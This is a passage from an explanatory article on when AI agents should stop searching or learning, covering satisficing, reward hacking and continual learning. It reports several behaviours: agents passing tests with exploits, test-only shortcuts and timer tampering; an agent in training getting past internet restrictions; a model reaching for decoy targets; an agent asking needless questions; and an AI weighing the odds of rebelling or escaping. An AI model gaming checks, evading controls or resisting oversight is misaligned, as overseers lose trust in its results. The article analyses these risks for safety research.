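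SCOUT fully opened 83% of simulated doors within 20 steps when it adjusted its belief once per step, and 97% when it did so five times per step. A policy of the same design without adaptation opened 61%, and a version that took in the record of earlier attempts but did not explicitly correct a belief opened 68%. On a real robot, SCOUT needed an average of 1.8 to 3.7 attempts to move an unevenly weighted bar, depending on the task and the centre of mass, compared with 3.0 to 6.1 without adaptation. There were only ten trials per condition.

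The ability to adapt also depends on training. Li and colleagues trained SCOUT on only part of the range of hidden properties, then tested it on the parts they had left out. The policy without adaptation had trained on the whole range. The table gives the average number of attempts before success.

| Task | SCOUT, properties seen in training | SCOUT, properties left out | No adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
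| Pick up an uneven bar | 2.25 | 4.56 | 4.96 |
| Push an uneven bar | 4.48 | 6.34 | 7.95 |
| Slide a brick | 3.14 | 3.36 | 6.39 |

SCOUT kept nearly all of its advantage with the brick but lost most of it when picking up the bar. The properties left out of training lay between ones it had trained on, so a wholly new kind of object might be even harder.

### Games without instructions

Both robots already knew their goal. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by the organisation ARC Prize, come with no instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions the agent uses compared with people, so aimless exploration lowers it.

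ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes observations to the model and actions back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations instead of losing parts of them. The two best scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparison is between scores in the same row of the table.

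| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns use the same weights, so the gap shows how much a frozen model's success in an unfamiliar environment can depend on what it retains during the task. An agent that forgets which answers it has ruled out can do little better than guess at random. Better memory also shortened the search. On the games Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. At maximum effort with this harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

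OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning and condensing old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

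OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness also runs them under conditions that differ from training, which may explain some of the gap. The comparison also changes two things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

The gap also doesn't measure progress between models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That improvement is still large, and it must come from differences between the models, such as their training. A good memory evidently helps most when the model already knows how to investigate a new game.

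ARC Prize reports the two sets of results separately because they measure different things. It does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. A wrong move in a game does no lasting harm, so a high score doesn't show that an agent would explore a company's live systems safely.

### What each kind of stopping costs

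Ending training early usually means the policy sees fewer environments. Cursor's coding agent, Composer, never trains on the same problem twice, so halving its reinforcement learning would halve the number of problems it sees. But more training on the same few environments can worsen performance in new ones. When Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started with. Stopping sooner would have helped, though training on more levels would probably have helped more.

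The harm from shorter training also depends on whether the agent adapts. Suppose shorter training leaves the guessing agent less sure of the answer, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. An agent that always repeats A now succeeds 40% of the time instead of 60%. An agent that eliminates wrong answers still always succeeds, but its average number of wrong guesses rises from 0.5 to 0.85.

A low confidence threshold within a task can remove this protection. Suppose the agent starts with the original probabilities and can check answers privately but submit only one. It submits as soon as its confidence in any answer reaches the threshold.

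| Confidence threshold | Average number of checks | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 70% | 1 | 90% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 100% |

With a 50% threshold, the agent submits A without checking anything. With a 70% threshold, it checks A first and, if A is wrong, submits B, which is now 75% likely. Raising the threshold to 80% requires 0.4 more checks on average and removes all the remaining errors. A threshold on results can have a similar effect. An agent that accepts any 30-minute journey will never find out whether the side street is open.

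A give-up rule causes trouble if it ends the task while the agent is still learning. SCOUT's successful door openings took 12.8 steps on average, with a maximum of 20, so a limit of ten steps would have cut short at least 28% of them. A limit based on familiar tasks is likely to be too tight for unfamiliar ones, because the agent also has to find out what it is dealing with.

A drawback of within-task adaptation is that the agent may lose what it learned when the task ends. RoboAda starts each task from the same initial beliefs, so if a joint is permanently weak, it has to estimate the weakness again in every task, and the robot moves badly until the estimate is right. Continual learning could store the correction in the weights after a few tasks. This is the best reason to keep learning in a changed environment, though it does not show that novelty requires endless learning. If a few numbers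 can describe the change, saving the estimate in a file between tasks would work about as well.

Storing a correction in a network's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new tasks overwrites the weights needed for old ones. Suppose a robot with a half-strength motor learns to double all its commands. If an engineer then replaces the motor, the robot will move twice as far as it should, and its original behaviour may be lost. A robot with a frozen policy and a temporary correction could drop the correction. Li and colleagues list avoiding forgetting as an advantage of keeping SCOUT's weights fixed, though they didn't measure how much a version with changing weights would forget. Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old tasks into the new training data and testing every update on both old and new tasks.

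A network that has trained for a long time on changing data can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Forgetting shows up as a lower score on old tasks, but loss of plasticity may go unnoticed until conditions change and the agent adapts more slowly. A developer could check for it by training the current version and an early saved version on the same new task. If the early version learns faster, the updates since then have probably done harm, and the developer may do better to retrain from it.

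An agent that learns only from live use has a further problem with rare situations, because it must encounter one before it can learn from it. If a fault occurs in one task in 10,000, continual learning cannot help the first customer who encounters it. Only training beforehand or adaptation within the task can.

### When to explore and when to ask

An agent in an unfamiliar state can try something, or it can stop and ask a person. Suppose that in the three-answer game the agent loses one point for each wrong guess and c points for asking a person who knows the answer. Eliminating answers leads to half a wrong guess on average, so the agent should ask at the start if c is below 0.5 and otherwise guess. If a wrong guess deletes a customer's data and loses 100 points, the agent should ask whenever asking loses fewer than 50 points. Working on a copy of the data would reduce the penalty for a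 wrong guess and make exploring worthwhile again.

This calculation depends on the agent's probabilities, which are least reliable in an unfamiliar state. *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake et al., 2022) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. Exploration reduces only the epistemic kind. A coding agent that doesn't know what a setting does can read the documentation or test it. If a server fails at random, the agent can send a hundred more requests and still not know whether the next one will succeed.

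Some researchers want an agent to explore during training where it lacks knowledge, and after release to flag states in which it doesn't know what to do. Common designs can fail at this because many standard policy networks are provably overconfident about extreme inputs. Two popular ways of estimating uncertainty are to compare the answers of several networks, or of one network with random parts switched off, but neither is guaranteed to give a meaningful estimate for such inputs. An agent may therefore carry on confidently in states where it should ask for help.

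Comparing a few hypotheses has a related weakness. RoboAda's weights always add up to one, so a high weight means only that a hypothesis predicts better than the other two. If the gripper broke in a way that none of them describes, one would still get the highest weight. The guessing agent gets a clearer warning. If A, B and C have all failed, the answer must be something it had not considered, so it has nothing sensible left to try and should ask.

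Prediction errors can give a more general warning. Some of the policies in the RoboAda study predict what the camera will show after the next batch of commands. For one of these, Cosmos Policy, Zhang and colleagues measured how far the real outcome differed from the prediction. They then compared random pairs of episodes, one normal and one with a hidden change. For most kinds of change, the changed episode had the larger error in 97–100% of pairs, but this fell to 78–83% for loads that acted only after the robot grasped something. A developer could have the robot stop and call for help when the error is large. But the error can be measured only after the robot has moved, which is too late if the first movement can do serious damage.

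An agent also has to be willing to ask, and training can make it ask too often or too rarely. Composer learned to ask needless questions when its reward made asking safer than editing, while some of the models in the tests on impossible tasks rarely asked for help when they could. Freezing the policy preserves the agent's habit, good or bad, while continual learning can change a good one. For the most dangerous actions, developers can use safeguards that don't depend on the habit. The program around the agent can let it explore freely in a copy of the environment and require a person's approval for anything it cannot undo, however confident the agent is.

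## Where arguments about satisficing confuse the three cases

People who write about satisficing AI usually mean one kind of stopping but don't always say which. Some are writing about what an agent wants rather than about stopping. A conclusion that holds in one case may be false in the others.

### Satisficers that turn into maximisers

Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) starts with an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The agent is content once its expected utility reaches a target. If utility is the number of paperclips and the target is nine, the agent is content once it is 90% sure it has built ten, so it has no reason to turn the rest of the universe into paperclips.

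Armstrong argues that this agent is still dangerous if it can rewrite itself. With U as its utility and E as the expected value,

E[U, if an agent maximising U exists] ≥ E[U, if an agent satisficing U exists],

because a maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. (He sets aside cases in which others punish an agent for being a maximiser.) Suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching its target. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser and let that agent carry out the plan. If rewriting itself is simple, this is the easier route. Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers manage to rule out every variant of this move.

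The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is one acceptable way to reach the target, but not that the agent will choose it. An agent that already expects to reach its target has no need to change. A commenter called BruceyB gave an example where the agent does need to. Sally the Satisficer, whose target is an expected nine paperclips, is on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect nine. She therefore has to rewrite herself as a maximiser before the toss to meet her target.

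The case depends on Sally applying her rule to each offer while her target covers the whole game. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. She could also decide in advance to refuse the nine and change nothing else about herself. Another commenter noted that an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance already does this, and that it is still closer to a satisficer than to a pure maximiser because it can pick any strategy that meets the target.

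Other commenters replied that Armstrong had put the limit in the wrong place. If the utility function itself stops rising at nine paperclips, Sally's ten count as nine, and her expected utility is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself. The two designs also treat gambles differently. A 10^−100 chance of 10^101 paperclips gives an expected ten paperclips, which is enough to satisfy Armstrong's agent. An agent with the bounded utility function would find the gamble almost worthless, because it counts at most nine paperclips in any outcome.

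Armstrong answered that an agent with a bounded utility function is already a maximiser. It can always become slightly surer that the nine paperclips exist, for instance by counting them again. He and his main critic eventually agreed that one sort of satisficer tends to become a maximiser and the other sort is one from the start, and they treated the rest as a dispute about words.

The worry applies even to an agent that can't edit its own code. Commenters pointed out that a satisficer could reach its target by building a helper that gathers resources without limit, and that the helper might continue after the target was met. A paperclip machine that copies itself would be dangerous even if it weren't a maximiser.

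These arguments concern how an agent chooses its actions within a task, so they don't apply to ending training early. A developer who ends Composer's training once its average score clears a bar has not made an agent that stops looking for better actions when it reaches that score, and the training program can't turn itself into something else. Freezing the policy affects only part of the argument. An agent without access to its own weights can't rewrite them, but a coding agent could still write a maximising helper without changing its weights, such as a script that tries 10,000 versions of a function overnight and keeps the fastest.

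Continual learning might let an agent rewrite itself indirectly, if it could predict its own updates and behave in whatever way the next one would strengthen. Ordinary updates were enough to produce Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions, without any such prediction.

### What training strengthens

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) disputes many people's expectation that an agent trained by reinforcement learning will end up pursuing reward itself. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward.

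Turner's main example is a robot that puts away trash. Each time it does, a person presses a button that triggers a weight update, which strengthens whatever led to the press, such as recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has never strengthened pressing it or planning to press it. The robot's decisions still come from habits about trash, so he sees no reason for it to seize the button.

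The argument relies on limited exploration. Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the most reward, but only under conditions that real agents don't meet. One of them, value iteration, repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding state back to the states that lead to it, however far away they are. Turner says that under such conditions a learning algorithm could force you to cross the world to take drugs, just because the drugs would be very rewarding. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so real agents leave many actions untried. For the same reason, he advises developers to keep the button away from the robot until it can understand what pressing it would do.

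In the comments on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that an agent that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. He argued that training should therefore come to favour seeking reward, and that limited exploration would prevent this only if reward and task success matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave human ratings as a case where they don't match, because an agent can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. If honest work earned 0.80 on average and work aimed at the rater earned 0.82, the small advantage would be there on every task, so the agent would not have to stumble on anything rare.

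Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defended part of Turner's position. Early in training, reward and task success often occur together, so the agent may come to value either or both. A sufficiently capable agent that has come to value the task might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it values.

Turner made a related suggestion, that an agent might pass up a tempting reward because it foresees how the resulting update would change it. Jacob Cannell replied that an agent that can predict its future updates can also predict the reward, and will take it unless something else counts against doing so. This is a serious objection for agents that plan with a model of the world, because they can assess actions they have never taken. A coding agent that has never overwritten a test could read the grading script and see that overwriting the test would pass. Whether it does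 so depends on whether its planner looks for high predicted reward or for working code. Deliberate exploration also weakens Turner's suggestion. If developers give an agent a bonus for visiting new states, it tries more things and leaves fewer exploits undiscovered.

In September 2023, Turner added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods change the probabilities of actions the agent has taken and don't use a model of the world to plan. The argument is still relevant to current products, since Cursor trains Tab by policy gradient.

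Even with those methods, an agent can become more likely to do something it has never tried, because all its behaviour depends on the same weights. For example, EleutherAI's model later cheated in ways that weren't in its training examples.

Turner's claim is about weight updates, so it does not apply once a developer has frozen the policy. It still applies to continual learning by policy gradient, but it is less reassuring there because the agent keeps exploring and can find new exploits.

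The claim doesn't apply to within-task search. Suppose one candidate in best-of-n passes the tests without fixing the bug, while another fixes the bug but fails a faulty test. The selection program will pick the first. By Turner's definition, the model and the selection program together are a reward optimiser, even if the model alone is not.

### Giving an AI what it wants

Redwood Research's 2026 proposal *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* is about an AI's motives, although it sounds as if it were about satisficing. Training can give an AI wants that its developers never intended, and some of these may be easy to satisfy. For example, an AI might want a high score for its own sake. The developers could give it one on every task unless they caught it behaving dangerously. The AI would then have less reason to cheat or to escape their control. The proposal compares such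 wants to hunger, which good people feel too, but which would lead almost anyone to steal if they could not otherwise eat.

To find the right payment, developers would offer the AI a choice. It could take a guaranteed payment, or a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust the payment until the AI was roughly indifferent. If the neutral outcome is worth nothing to the AI, the payment is then worth 99% of the best cheap outcome. An AI with only cheap wants should rebel only if its chance of success is above

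0.99 × its confidence that the developers will pay.

If it is 90% confident, it would need a chance of success above 89%.

Redwood Research acknowledges that this could fail if the AI conceals its wants, disbelieves the promise, or also has ambitious wants that no cheap payment satisfies. If 90% of an AI's motivation is cheap to satisfy and the other 10% is a desire for power, satisfying the 90% could leave the desire for power driving its behavior, although the AI would still risk losing its payment if caught. There is very little evidence yet about what real models want. In two trial conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having such preferences, though in one it reluctantly chose a charity donation.

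A satisfied AI can still search for a long time. If it mainly wants to help, it may compare hundreds of proofs before choosing one. An agent that stops at the first passing patch may still want a high score. Redwood Research does mention that a satisfied AI may become lazier. The AI might stop after its code fails the tests for the tenth time, because it has less to gain by continuing. Redwood Research counts this as a possible loss of usefulness, to test for and perhaps train away. It also expects some reward hacking to be "hardwired", which a payment would not remove.

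The proposal is compatible with a frozen policy. To satisfy an AI that wants reward, developers can compute a weight update using a high reward and leave the deployed model unchanged. Continual learning makes this harder. If the same reward satisfies the AI and trains the deployed weights, giving every task full marks means good and bad work are rewarded equally. The proposal allows a small bonus for performance, but the bonus would be the only part of the reward that distinguishes good work from bad, and the AI could learn to exploit it.

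### A frozen agent can still search

Training-time exploration ends when the developer freezes the policy. The agent can still search after that, comparing as many options within a task as its program allows. Within 10 to 15 rounds, the frozen models that looked for faster GPU kernels found programs suited only to the test conditions.

The two pauses that OpenAI announced in August and September 2026 also differed in what they stopped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first as a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That pause covered only training, although right after the Hugging Face attack OpenAI had separately suspended frontier models in its research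 clusters where they could run code or use internet tools. The September pause also covered models in use. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a model without changing its weights. Training and internal inference resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Pausing only training would have kept updates from strengthening such behaviour, but a frozen model with the same tools could still have found the gap in the restrictions.

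### Exploits that are good enough

An agent that accepts the first adequate answer avoids many exploits that a long search would select, but it can still accept an exploit, contrary to what some people infer. A stop-on-success rule depends only on the score, so an exploit that clears the threshold ends the search just as a legitimate answer does.

The protection also shrinks as the threshold rises. Suppose 1% of an agent's attempts are exploits that always score 100, and its honest attempts have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100. The agent accepts the first attempt that reaches the threshold.

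| Threshold | Attempts that are honest and pass | Accepted answers that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.5% | 2% |
| 90 | 9.9% | 9% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 50% |

Best-of-100 would return an exploit 63% of the time. Even the strictest threshold here does somewhat better, but a developer who sets the threshold at 99 loses most of the benefit of satisficing.

Whether an agent cheats on very hard tasks also depends on its policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, with decoy targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. The newer Astra never tried to reach them and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. These are the developer's own results from one simulated setting, so they don't establish that Astra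 avoids exploits elsewhere.

### Learning without maximising

A continual learner never stops adjusting, but it need not be one of the best agents, or try to be. It is easy to mistake it for an agent that is never satisfied. The definition given by Abel and colleagues may encourage this mistake because it refers to the best agents, although it defines a kind of problem.

Suppose a coding agent knows two ways of updating a database. Method A works 80% of the time and method B 95%. The agent's learning rule keeps the current method as long as that method has succeeded in at least 70 of the last 100 tasks, and otherwise switches. If the agent starts with A, it will usually stay with A and never discover that B is better. If a software update then cuts A's success rate to 40%, the agent will switch to B. The agent keeps learning, because every new result can affect its policy, but it doesn't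 look for the best method. Simon's chooser also adapts without maximising, by lowering the aspiration level when good options prove scarce.

An agent can also maximise without learning. A chess program with fixed weights that always plays the move it rates highest is a maximiser, but it doesn't learn from the games it plays.

Turner gives another reason to doubt the inference, which is that a learning rule that raises expected reward need not produce an agent that pursues reward. But Christiano's objection still applies. If aiming at the score gives a slight advantage on every task, more updates will give that advantage more time to take effect. So a learner that always pushes its proxy reward higher is more likely to end up maximising it than one that updates only when its results are poor. Developers choose which rule to use, and both let the agent learn for as long as it runs.

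### Capped rewards and early stopping

A developer might cap the reward in training, hoping the agent will learn to do enough and then stop. The cap removes the benefit of scoring above it, but it doesn't favour honest ways of reaching it. If an exploit and honest work both reach the cap, the agent may learn whichever takes less effort.

Suppose a coding agent has to make a program faster. It earns one point for each percentage point of measured speed-up and loses half a point for each tool call. It can rewrite the slow part properly, or add a shortcut that works only for the inputs in the speed test.

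| Solution | Measured speed-up | Tool calls | Reward without a cap | Reward with speed-up capped at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper rewrite | 60% | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Shortcut for the test inputs | 40% | 4 | 38 | 38 |

Without the cap, training favours the proper rewrite. The cap removes any reward for the rewrite's extra speed, but its extra tool calls still reduce the reward, so training favours the exploit instead. The resulting agent stops early, after four calls, but its program is no faster for real users.

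Removing the penalty for tool calls doesn't solve the problem. Both solutions then earn 40 points, so training doesn't favor the honest rewrite over the shortcut. Many training methods also discount later rewards. With a discount of 1% per call, the rewrite would be worth 29.6 points and the shortcut 38.4. In the discussion of Armstrong's essay, one commenter observed that people usually want satisfaction quickly. The reply was that an agent built this way maximises speed.

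A cap does help against elaborate exploits with extreme scores. Suppose the agent could spend 50 calls tampering with the timer and record a speed-up of 500%. Without the cap, this would earn 475 points, far more than the honest rewrite's 45. With the cap, it would earn 15, less than the rewrite's 25. But a developer who uses a cap still has to find and close the loopholes that take few calls.

The cap also doesn't determine when the agent stops. Suppose the agent has a program that seems to reach the cap, but there is an 8% chance of a hidden error that would reduce the 40 points to zero. Each further check halves that chance, so the first check adds 1.6 points to the expected reward, the second 0.8 and the third 0.4. If each check carries a penalty of half a point, an agent maximising its expected reward makes two checks and stops. Without a penalty, each check still adds a little, so the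 agent never has a reason to stop, which is why Armstrong's agent keeps counting its paperclips. The early stop comes from the penalty on effort, as it does with Composer, and a developer can apply such a penalty with or without a cap.

Training with a capped reward may not even give the agent a capped goal. Turner points out that selecting for reward also selects for whatever correlates with it. An agent rewarded for speed-ups of up to 40% might have learned to make programs faster without any limit, and could continue past 40% in deployment. A developer who needs the search to end at a given result can put a stop-on-success rule in the program that runs the agent, where it works regardless of what goal the agent has learned.

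The table lists each claim, the case it concerns and how far it carries over.

| Claim | Case | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A satisficer may become a maximiser or build one (Armstrong and commenters) | Choosing actions within a task | Doesn't apply to ending training; freezing can prevent self-rewriting but not helpers; continual learning may allow indirect self-rewriting |
| Training doesn't reinforce behaviour the agent never tries (Turner) | Weight updates by policy gradient | Applies to continual learning, where exploration goes on; doesn't apply to best-of-n |
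| Satisfying cheap wants makes an AI safer (Redwood Research) | Motives | Sets no stopping point for training, within-task search or continual learning |
| A frozen agent does not search | Freezing | False of within-task search |
| An agent that stops at good enough cannot use exploits | Within-task search | False whenever an exploit clears the threshold |
| A continual learner must be a maximiser | Continual learning | False in general; depends on the learning rule |
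| A capped reward in training makes an agent stop early in use | Reward during training | Unreliable; early stopping comes from the cost of effort or an outside rule |
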